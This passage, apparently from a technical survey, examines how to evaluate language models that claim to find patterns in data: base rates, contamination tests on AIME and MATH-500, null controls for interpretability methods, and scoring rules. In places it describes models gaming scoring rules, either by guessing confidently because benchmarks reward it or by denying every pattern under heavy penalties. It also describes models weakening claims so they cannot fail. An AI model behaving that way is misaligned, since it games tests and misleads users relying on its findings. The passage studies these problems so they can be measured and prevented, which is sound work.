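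*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when D − F is small, which means the model can barely distinguish signal from noise. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate is negative whenever the model makes claims less often than its false-positive rate would predict. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but a clearly negative one suggests that the false-positive rate from the test doesn't apply to the real questions.

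A low detection rate can make real patterns look rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about 20% of the fault patterns in customer-facing agents. If such a judge reports faults in 10% of cases, the true rate could be 29 to 56%, a range the paper gives only as a rough illustration. If it reports none, the true rate could be almost anything. If a model were tested on strong signals and then used on weak ones, its detection rate would also be lower than the evaluator thinks, so the estimated base rate would be too low.

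A more direct approach is to test a random sample of the model's claims on new data. The share that hold up is an estimate of precision, though the retest will have its own errors.

Expert opinion is a weak substitute for a measured base rate. When Colquhoun assumed that 10% of tested effects are real, Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, called the figure wholly unrealistic and gave their own gut feeling as over 50%. Eleven senior colleagues gave an average of 70% for their own hypotheses, and 22 of 25 recent papers (88%) reported support for theirs. Loiselle and Ramchandra admit that their survey is somewhat circular, since the colleagues judged their success by significance tests, and that publication bias may have inflated the figure from the papers. The disagreement matters because, for a test at the 5% level with 80% power,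 36% of positive results are false at a base rate of 10%, but only 5% at a base rate of 55%.

When nobody can settle the base rate, the evaluator should report precision over a plausible range. For base rates of 5 to 25%, precision is 12 to 47% for the first shop model and 39 to 80% for the cautious one. It also helps to give the base rate at which a claim is as likely to be true as false, F/(D + F), because a user who doesn't know the actual base rate may well have an opinion on whether it is higher than that. This break-even rate is 27% for the first model and 8% for the cautious one.

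Replication on new data can make a claim credible even when the base rate is low. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make this argument about published research in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. In the shop example, suppose the model examines a second, independent dataset for each of its 350 claims. It would repeat about 64 of the true claims and 81 of the false ones, raising precision from 23% to 44%. A third dataset would raise it to 68%. Running the model again on the same table would not raise precision in this way.

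### Whether the published record skews what models expect

Language models learn about research largely from published papers, which are a poor guide to how often hypotheses are true. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and co-workers, in which 96% of results in standard psychology papers supported the hypothesis, compared with 44% in Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before the results are known. Part of the difference may come from researchers choosing riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports. But 96% is hard to explain without selection, because tests with 80% power would support only about 80% of hypotheses even if all of them were true.

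Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI systems built to do research will inherit this skew and make it worse. The paper defines a "null result gap":

null result gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

Chauhan assumes that 92% of hypotheses in psychology are presented as successful and subtracts a replication rate of 36%, which gives a gap of 0.56. The estimated gap is 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan describes all three figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and says the fields are not representative of science because their replication problems are unusually well documented. The calculation also treats a failed replication as a false hypothesis, although a replication can miss a real effect.

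The claim that AI systems amplify the gap has much weaker support. Chauhan assumes that the skew grows by a factor of 1.4 when a system retrieves papers, 1.3 when it writes a summary and 1.2 when an automated reviewer evaluates the result, which multiply to 2.18. These factors are loosely based on studies of related problems, and nobody has measured them in a working system. Because the definition requires each factor to be at least 1, the calculation cannot show that a system reduces the skew. The paper also uses the same name for the 2.18 figure and for its product with the gap itself (0.56 × 2.18, or 1.22), so the two are easy to confuse.

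The mechanism is still plausible. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A system that retrieved only the early literature would find many supporting experiments but miss a large replication across many laboratories that found little support for the effect. It could then propose new interventions based on the effect.

Evidence about how models behave is mixed. Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human participants in experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that these simulated participants often produce larger effects than real people do, and sometimes significant effects where the original study found none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) also notes a tendency to overestimate effects. But *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science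 Studies with Language Models* (2025) tested 14 studies from a large replication project and found that simulated participants seldom reproduced the effects that had failed to replicate in people. If models simply repeated the positive literature, they should have reproduced those effects too. However, 14 studies is a small sample, and the project's results may have been in the models' training data.

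An evaluator can test for skewed expectations by checking whether a model makes more false claims on null tables when the columns are named after a well-known pair of variables than when they have neutral names.

### How often the evidence would appear anyway

Likelihood ratios also help judge a single piece of evidence. Suppose a model reports that a new window display attracted customers, based on a rise in sales the following week. If sales rise in 50% of ordinary weeks and would rise in 60% of weeks after an effective display, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Sales did rise, but they probably would have risen without the new display.

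Tests for contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data, depend on base rates. In one common test, the evaluator asks the model to complete a question from its first part. If the continuation closely matches the real ending, the evaluator concludes that the model saw the question in training. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a model can complete a question it has never seen.

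*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured this with seven open models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems came out after all seven models, so any match on those problems is a false positive. Three of the models could have seen the 2025 problems.

No model exactly reproduced the rest of a problem after seeing 40% or 60% of its words. After seeing 80%, the models did so 8.6% of the time, or 6.2% on the 2026 problems alone. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left at 80%. A looser criterion, scoring at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, produced false positives even at 60%. The average rate was 2.1%, and the highest for any model was 6.7%.

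The zero for exact matches is less precise than it appears. Anand gives an upper limit of 0.9%, calculated as if the seven models' answers to each problem were independent. If all seven tended to succeed or fail on the same problems, the limit would be closer to 6%, the limit for 60 independent answers.

Anand then examined MATH-500, an older set of 500 problems that models may well have seen. With 60% of each problem shown, the ROUGE-L criterion flagged 384 completions across the seven models. Short endings were much easier to match. The criterion flagged 31.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's completions when at most eight words remained, but 5.5% when at least 25 remained.

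Some flags might have arisen because mathematics problems share stock phrases, such as "Express your answer as a common fraction". To test this, Anand used a permutation null that compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. A flag counted as explained if the match with the real ending was no better than the top 1% of these mismatched comparisons. Anand had predicted that stock phrases would explain at least 30% of the flags, but they explained only 21%.

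Shuffling also makes the null too easy to reject here. Many endings are predictable from the beginning of the same problem, and swapping endings between problems removes that predictability. For example, if a problem introduces a quantity and ends by asking for it, a model can guess the last few words without having memorised them.

A better control tests other models on the same problem. Anand counted a flag as specific to a model only if models from other families typically failed to complete the same problem, with a median ROUGE-L below 0.5. The table shows the effect of this control and the exact-match rates when the models saw 80% of each problem.

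| Model | MATH-500 flags, 60% shown | Flags left after the control | Exact matches on MATH-500, 80% shown | Exact matches on AIME, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6% | 11.4% | 25.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.6% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 11.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8% | 1.6% | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 1.4% | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.0% | 1.6% | 11.0% | 11.7% |

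Olmo's exact-match rate at 80% is no higher on the old problems than on the recent ones, so a match there is almost no evidence of memorisation. The evidence that Qwen2.5-7B has memorised some of the problems is much stronger. About half of its flags remain after the control, and the share of problems with a remaining flag stays between 9.8% and 12.0% however much of the problem the model is shown.

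The control can also remove true positives. If every model family trained on the same leaked problem, all of them might complete it, and the control would remove the flag. This may have happened here to some extent, since four of the five comparison models for Qwen2.5 come from the same company or build on its models.

The absence of flags is also weak evidence. The R1-Distill models have almost no specific flags, yet they derive from Qwen2.5-Math models, one of which reproduced 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly in earlier research. They may have lost the ability to reproduce the problems but still benefit from having seen them. Anand recommends showing no more than 60% of a problem, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and reporting the result alongside the false-positive rate on recent problems of the same style.

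## Checking that a pattern means what the model says it means

A pattern can be real while the explanation for it is wrong. Suppose temperature and customer numbers are correlated in the shop's records, and the correlation recurs the next year. The model's explanation is that warm weather brings people out. But the shop is in a seaside town where the school holidays fall in the warmest weeks. If the holidays bring the customers, the correlation will recur every summer even though the model's explanation is false. A permutation test can't distinguish the two explanations, because shuffling the customer column breaks its link with both temperature and holidays.

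*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a small example of this problem. The researchers hid the term 0.4 sin 3x in data and had a model propose formulas for it. In each of three runs, the model made eight proposals, and an automatic filter accepted two to five of them. All the accepted formulas were wrong, because the model proposed terms such as sin πx and sin 3.7x but never sin 3x. When the data contained only noise, the model again made eight proposals per run, and the filter rejected them all. The filter could distinguish a wave from noise, but it accepted wrong formulas for the wave.

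### Three rates for testing explanations

The paper distinguishes two kinds of test. A descriptive test measures the property that suggested the claim, such as the correlation between temperature and customers. A consequence test checks for something else that should hold if the claim is true, for example that warm days are also busier during term time.

Three rates summarise how the tests perform:

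- The null acceptance rate is the share of null candidates that pass the descriptive test. A null candidate is an explanation that the researchers have built to lack the content it is supposed to have.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that pass the descriptive test.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that also pass the consequence test.

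The first two are a false-positive rate and a detection rate, for explanations instead of datasets. The third resembles precision, except that it relies on a second test that can itself be wrong.

### An empty model that predicts itself perfectly

Physicists often describe a complicated system with a few variables. For example, they can predict the average temperature of a cooling cup of tea fairly well from its current average temperature, without tracking the molecules. A reduced description with this property "closes", and closure is a standard test of whether the reduction is good.

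Now consider a reduction that maps every state of the system to zero:

Q(x) = 0

A candidate that is always zero predicts its own future perfectly but contains no information about the system. The researchers tried this empty candidate on 129 published chaotic systems, and it passed the closure test on 124 of them (96%). The five failures were numerical accidents caused by undefined values in the systems' equations, and a version that avoids those calculations passed on all 129. More data would not make the candidate fail, because zero remains predictable over any length of observation.

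The second test asks whether the reduced description preserves measurements that the researchers chose beforehand:

preservation = 1 − (squared error in the rebuilt measurements) / (variation of the measurements around their average)

A description that keeps everything scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0 or less. The researchers required a score above 0.5, and the empty candidate did not meet that requirement on any of the 129 systems.

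The tests also need to accept correct reductions. On 24 constructed systems with known answers, closure alone accepted 47 of 72 null candidates. Closure and preservation together accepted none of them and accepted all 24 correct reductions. When a program had to estimate the reductions from the system, 17 of 24 passed both tests. On the chaotic systems, the same program never found a reduction that passed both, so the benchmark shows that the two tests reject an empty candidate there, but not that they would accept a good one.

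Language models can produce empty candidates too. A model whose claim fails a test may weaken the claim until it can't fail, for example by changing "each extra degree brings in two customers" to "customer numbers respond to conditions". The paper recommends adding such weakened claims to the list of nulls, though the researchers haven't tried this.

### A score that ignores the claim

The same paper tested claims that a particular mapping translates one language model's activations into another's. The descriptive test accepted a mapping if it predicted the second model's activations well or if a similarity score called CKA exceeded 0.5. CKA compares the two sets of activations without using the mapping, so randomly rotating the mapping ruined its predictions but left CKA unchanged.

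This test accepted 12 of 20 null evaluations in Pythia language models and 12 of 15 in models of proteins. For the consequence test, the researchers changed the activations in the first model, used the mapping to transfer the change to the second, and checked whether both models' outputs shifted in similar ways. The consequence test rejected every null and accepted the genuine mapping in all seven pairs of models.

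CKA caused nearly all the false acceptances. Prediction accuracy alone would have accepted only two of the 35 nulls, but it would have rejected the genuine mapping in at least two of the three protein pairs.

### Features that pass one test and fail another

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that splits another network's activations into thousands of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually name a feature after whatever tends to be present when it is active. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used enrichment as its descriptive test. Enrichment is how often a word or word fragment comes next when the feature is active, divided by how often it comes next in general. A feature passed if this ratio was above 4.

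The researchers trained four SAEs on Pythia models and tested four null features for each: a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 failed, so the null acceptance rate was zero. But these nulls were very easy to reject. None scored above 1.2, while the real features used to make the noisy copies scored 137 to 187. In an earlier version of the experiment, one noisy copy scored 69 and passed. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of all possible nulls, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 17%.

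For the consequence test, the researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and used ablation, which means removing a feature's contribution and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. If a feature really serves the model's prediction of a particular word, removing it should do more damage where that word comes next than elsewhere:

S = (extra loss where the word comes next − extra loss elsewhere) / standard error

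Here loss measures prediction error. A feature passed if S exceeded 1.96 and the first loss was positive. The researchers ran the same test on control features that were active about as often and as strongly but were associated with a different word.

Of the 600 features, 191 had too few occurrences of their word in the test text and four had no suitable control. Ablation supported 45% of the remaining 405 (95% interval 29 to 58%), compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. Each feature's three controls counted as a pass only if at least two passed. If only the first control is used, the control pass rate is 2%. Enrichment is therefore evidence of what a feature does, but more than half of the accepted features lacked support from this test.

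Some of those features may have had effects that ablation missed. The researchers also removed directions that should strongly affect the prediction of the chosen word, to measure how often ablation misses an effect.

| Model and layer | Features supported | Controls supported | Strong directions detected | Strong directions with the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
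| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |

In the larger model, removing these directions often did more damage elsewhere than at the chosen word, so they don't show how sensitive the test is there. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the directions and supported 40% of the features. Correcting for the 10% it missed would raise the 40% only to about 45%. But the directions were chosen for their strong effects, and the test may miss weaker effects more often.

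Ablation also misses features that have a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a network in which two parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Removing A leaves the output unchanged because B still produces it, even though A could also produce it alone.

A second test, which switched features on where they were normally inactive, supported more of the 405 (65%), and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The second test had no matched controls, so some of its passes may not be specific to the word.

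After seeing their first results, the researchers revised parts of the method, including how they chose each feature's word and how they removed it. The main finding doesn't depend on these revisions, because the first run gave 46% for selected features and 7% for controls.

### Earlier null controls in interpretability

Researchers have used null controls of this kind to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a neural network to its answer. In 2018 Adebayo and co-workers proposed replacing the network's weights with random values and checking whether the map changes. If it looks much the same, it can't be explaining what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts that two methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this check. A second check is whether the map changes when the network is trained on shuffled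 labels. Passing both checks is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can change with the weights and still be useless.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang applied a similar idea to probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. They also tested probes on control tasks with meaningless labels. A probe that does nearly as well on those labels is flexible enough to learn almost anything, so its success on real labels is weak evidence that the network encodes the property.

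Leavitt (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and urged researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that a test could clearly refute.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested. The paper warns that a similar correction won't be enough for neural networks, where a result can be far above chance and still no better than a random network's.

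Researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. They then trained the same kind of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better. Layers with random weights can pass on information about which words are in the text, and a probe can learn from that.

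BERT may still have learned something about sentiment from its training. Its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, and a test with 1,000 sentences could miss a modest improvement.

The researchers also re-examined a claim that language models contain a map of the world. In Pythia-160M, a probe could explain about 45% of the variance in places' coordinates using only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words before any further processing. After the embeddings passed through random layers, the figure was still about 38%. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones by the end of the network. The geographical pattern is real, but most of it was already in the embeddings rather than added by the later layers.

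SAEs also find explainable features in random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. A language model described what activated each feature and was scored on how well it could use the description to pick out examples where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers replaced the words' embeddings with random noise, scores fell almost to chance.

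The descriptions of the random networks' features may well be accurate, because a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, but they aren't evidence of anything the network learned. The number of different words that activated a feature was a better sign of learning. In the trained models this number grew in later layers, but in the random models most features continued to respond to only one or a few words.

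In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network but fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on how easily their features could be described (0.87 against 0.90), on identifying concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

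The comparison is less damning than it looks, because one of the closest competitors was only partly random. Its feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so up to 36% of each direction's squared length could be learned. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, though they reproduced 71% of the variance.

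*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) shows how such a control can change a claim. The researchers used an SAE to detect the effects of further training on a model, but the detection still worked when they replaced the SAE's learned directions with random ones. They kept the finding that training leaves a detectable trace but stopped presenting it as evidence about the SAE's features.

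Consequence tests need null controls as well. To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers can swap some of its internal values between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They first have to fit a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, random language models reached 100% accuracy on this test for a task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. The mapping, rather than the network, produced this accuracy. Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids the problem, but only by assuming that networks store information linearly.

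Some explanations beat random alternatives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits, sets of connections thought to perform a task, with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit did better. The evidence in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is weaker. The researchers thought six components explained how a network classifies particle jets, but 8 of 200 random sets of six did at least as well, which gives a permutation p-value of 9/201, or about 0.045.

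### Writing down the consequence before testing it

For the shop, an evaluator could test the model's explanation in five steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that it could be wrong: "Warm weather itself brings in customers, apart from any effect of the school holidays."
2. List the null candidates, including an empty claim and the strongest rival explanation. Here the rival is that the holidays account for the whole correlation.
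3. Write down something that must hold if the claim is true and would not hold for the nulls. For example, during term time, days at least 5 °C warmer than the month's average should have more customers than days at least 5 °C cooler.
4. Try the test on simulated tables, some in which only holidays matter and some in which temperature has an effect worth detecting.
5. Fix the test and its threshold, then apply it to records that neither the model nor the evaluator used to form the claim.

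The second step needs the most thought, because a weak null makes almost any explanation look good. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) calls the choice of null one of the most consequential decisions in its study of models trained on gene data. Its simplest null shuffles each gene's features. A stricter one shuffles the labels that mark which genes regulate each other, but only among pairs with similar co-expression (how much two genes tend to be active together), so a result has to beat what co-expression alone would produce. This matters because *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) concludes that the links between genes inside such models reflect co-expression rather than distinct information about regulation.

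Testing a pattern on data the model has not analysed is just as important. In *When AI Does Science* (2025), researchers checked three claims about radiation biology from KOSMOS, an AI system that carries out research, against null models such as random sets of genes. They judged one claim well supported, one plausible but unproven and one false. But they used the same datasets that KOSMOS had analysed, so a chance pattern in those data could have supported a claim in both analyses.

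The simulations in the fourth step give the test's likelihood ratio. Suppose the term-time test passes on 6% of the tables where only holidays matter and on 70% of those where temperature matters. A pass on the new records would then favour temperature over holidays by a factor of about 12, and a failure would favour holidays by a factor of about three. Neither result would distinguish temperature from sunshine. That would need a separate test, such as comparing warm cloudy days with cool cloudy ones.

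## Scoring answers so that confident claims about noise lose points

Developers tend to improve whatever a benchmark scores, so the scoring rule matters as much as the data. Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, if every dataset in a benchmark contains a pattern, a model that always claims to find one scores 100%.

A test with only a few null datasets still rewards a model for always claiming a pattern. If 90% of the datasets contain a signal, that strategy scores 90%, while the model from the shop example, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 30%, scores 79%. Always claiming a pattern beats that model whenever more than 78% of the datasets contain a signal.

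### The argument that common scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about factual questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing has the higher average score however small the chance is. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

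The paper traces the errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no rule that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual scoring doesn't reward abstaining.

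This reasoning shows what a model would do if it maximised its score, but it doesn't show that benchmark scoring is why real models guess. Vempala, who co-wrote the work, described it as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. One is a proof by Xu and co-workers that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The other is that people who rate answers during training prefer answers that agree with them. The three explanations are compatible, although OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that such errors are avoidable because a model can always abstain.

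*Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It proposes "open rubric" tests, which tell the model the penalty for an error. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper* describes the code for their experiment, which puts 4,326 factual questions to four models under different instructions about abstaining. This kind of experiment can test whether models respond to instructions, but not whether past benchmarks taught them to guess. The closest evidence for pattern-finding is Liu's experiment, in which stating a 5% rule sharply reduced false positives but also reduced detections of real patterns.

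### A payoff rule for claims

A simple alternative to accuracy gives +1 for a true claim, −L for a false one and 0 for no claim. If the probability of a signal is p, then:

expected payoff of a claim = p − L × (1 − p)

The expected score for claiming a signal is above zero only when p, the probability that the signal is real, is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1, p has to exceed 50%. With L = 3 it has to exceed 75%, and with L = 9, 90%.

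The evaluator can also choose the confidence threshold first and calculate the penalty from it. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. Their paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at about 67%.

The table shows the rule applied to 1,000 datasets. The cautious model, introduced in the discussion of base rates, has a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

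| Model | L = 1, 10% signals | L = 1, 50% signals | L = 9, 10% signals | L = 9, 50% signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims | −800 | 0 | −8,000 | −4,000 |
| Never claims | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop model | −190 | +250 | −2,350 | −950 |
| Cautious model | +15 | +275 | −345 | +75 |

At a base rate of 10%, the shop model makes 80 true claims and 270 false ones, so with L = 1 it scores −190. At 50%, it makes 400 true claims and 150 false ones and scores +250. The model behaves identically in both settings, but its users would do better to ignore its claims in the first and act on them in the second.

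L should reflect the harm of a false claim relative to the benefit of a true one. If a false lead costs the shopkeeper three times as much as a true one earns, L is 3. The model needs to know L and the base rate to judge whether a signal is probable enough to report. If the evaluator leaves out the base rate, the test partly measures whether the model guesses it correctly.

Because the model is told the penalty, the evaluator can also test whether it responds to changes in it by running the same tables with L set to 1, 3 and 9, in a fresh session each time. A model that follows the rule will make fewer claims as L rises, and its precision will be at least 50%, 75% and 90% respectively, apart from chance variation. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It tests how the model acts on its uncertainty without asking it to state a probability.

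### "There is no pattern" and "I can't tell"

The scoring rule gives 0 both for answering that there is no pattern and for answering that it's unclear, but the two answers mean different things to a user. A shopkeeper may stop recording temperature after hearing that it has no effect, but may keep recording it for another year after hearing that 100 days are too few to tell.

The right answer depends on the size of the pattern. Suppose half the tables contain a signal, and an ordinary correlation test at the 5% level finds nothing in one of them. If the signals explain 10% of the variance in customer numbers, the test detects about 90% of them, so the probability that this table contains a signal falls from 50% to about 10%, and "not related" is a fair answer. If the signals explain only 1%, the test detects about 17% of them, so the probability falls only to about 47%, and "these data can't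 settle it" is a better answer. The question should therefore specify the smallest pattern that matters.

To reward a model for distinguishing "not related" from "can't settle it", the evaluator can score denials the same way as claims: +1 for a correct "not related", −L for a wrong one and 0 for "can't settle it". With L = 3, the model maximizes its expected score by claiming a relationship when the probability of one is above 75%, denying it when the probability is below 25%, and abstaining in between. With L = 1, the two thresholds meet at 50%, so abstaining never has a higher expected score than the better of the other two answers. Plain accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers, which makes abstaining even less attractive.

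The options need to be explicit because models don't reliably hedge when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of answers to factual questions, 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging was only slightly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. It scored 0.56, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

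### Probability answers and the Brier score

A model can instead state the probability that a table contains a signal. The Brier score then measures the squared distance from the truth:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a signal dataset and 0 for a null one, and lower scores are better. A model that states an 80% probability of a signal for table 17, a null dataset, scores 0.8² = 0.64. The same answer on a signal dataset scores 0.2² = 0.04.

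The rule rewards honesty. If a model believes the probability is p and states q, its expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If a model assigns probability p to a signal being present and states q, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The first term doesn't depend on the stated probability, and the second is smallest when q equals p. For example, if a model assigns a 30% chance to a signal being present, its expected score is 0.21 if it states 30% and 0.46 if it states 80%.

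Suppose the shop model assigns a probability of 80% to each of its claims and 20% to everything else. The table compares this answer with some simpler ones at a base rate of 10%.

| Answers | Score on null datasets | Score on signal datasets | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Shop model, 80% or 20% | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Shop model, 23% or 3% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

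The shop model's original probabilities score worse than giving the base rate every time. The last row keeps the model's verdicts but replaces its probabilities with the share of each kind of verdict that had a real signal behind it, which was 23% when the model claimed a pattern and 3% when it didn't. With these probabilities, the model scores slightly better than the base rate, though its ability to find patterns hasn't changed.

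A scoring rule can reward a model for reporting its probabilities honestly, but those probabilities may be inaccurate. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that four families of open models were more confident in their fabrications than in their correct answers, with separation scores of 0.28 to 0.36. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that wrong answers usually came with somewhat lower confidence than correct ones, though confidence often stayed high, and one DeepSeek setting showed almost no difference. Because the two studies found opposite relationships between confidence and correctness, an evaluator has to check the particular model and task. Liu's forecasting agents stated probabilities that were too high, which suggests that the problem also occurs in data analysis.

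*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has a model choose one of ten bands, from "no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%), for the probability that its earlier answer was correct. In a test for patterns, the evaluator should ask for the probability that a pattern exists instead. A model that is 90% sure there is no pattern should then answer 10%. If it answered 90% because it was reporting confidence in its own judgment, a correct judgment about noise would be scored as a confident false claim.

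### Models that learn to deny every pattern

A heavy penalty for false claims can produce a model that never claims a pattern. With L = 9 and a base rate of 10%, both shop models would score higher if they never claimed one. Rewarding correct denials strengthens this incentive. On a set where 90% of the datasets are null, denying every pattern gives an accuracy of 90%, while the shop model's accuracy is 71%. GPT-6.1 Sol came close to denying every pattern under Liu's 5% rule, when it missed nearly all the real signals.

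A single total can hide this failure. "Always 10%" ignores the data, yet its Brier score of 0.09 is only slightly worse than the corrected shop model's 0.08. The difference is clear in the average stated probabilities, which are 19% on signal datasets and 9% on null ones for the corrected shop model, but 10% on both for "Always 10%".

For yes-or-no answers, the evaluator should publish the detection rate D and the false-positive rate F separately. A reader with a base rate B and a penalty L in mind can then work out the payoff per dataset:

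payoff = B × D − L × (1 − B) × F

The average of D and 1 − F can't replace the two rates because, like the difference D − F, it treats a missed signal and a false alarm as equally bad. In training, the share of null datasets needs as much care as the penalty. A model trained mostly on noise can score well by learning to expect noise, and it may keep expecting it in a field where real patterns are common.

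### Testing the grader with fluent explanations of noise

Free-text answers need a grader, either a person or another model, and a grader that accepts fluent nonsense weakens the penalty. If it marks a share a of false claims as true, then the effective penalty is:

effective L = (1 − a) × L − a

With a penalty of L = 1 and a grader that accepts a = 20% of false claims, the effective penalty is 0.6, and claiming a pattern raises the expected score whenever the probability that it is real is above 37.5%, instead of 50%. If the grader accepts half of the false claims, the effective penalty is zero.

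The evaluator can measure a by giving the grader explanations with known answers:

1. Collect correct explanations of patterns in signal tables, such as "customer numbers rise by about two for each extra degree".
2. Attach each explanation both to its own table and to a copy with the customer column shuffled. The prose is now identical and only the data differ.
3. Add fluent explanations that models have written about null tables, and correct answers of "not related" in both plain and polished prose.
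4. Show the grader one item at a time in random order, without revealing which tables are null.

If the grader accepts an explanation equally often with both tables, it is judging the prose. The plain denials test for the opposite bias, since a grader may mark down a correct "not related" because it seems unhelpful. The sample sizes for null datasets apply here too, so the evaluator needs at least 59 false explanations to put the grader's rate of accepting them below 5%.

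When the evaluator generated the data, it is safer to have a program do most of the grading. The program can look up which tables contain only noise, so the grader only has to decide whether the answer claims a pattern, which is much easier than deciding whether the claim is true.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far graders can be trusted on harder questions. The researchers had 26 language models propose hypotheses based on the background of recent preprints, then asked the preprints' authors to rate the proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt the idea. In total, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

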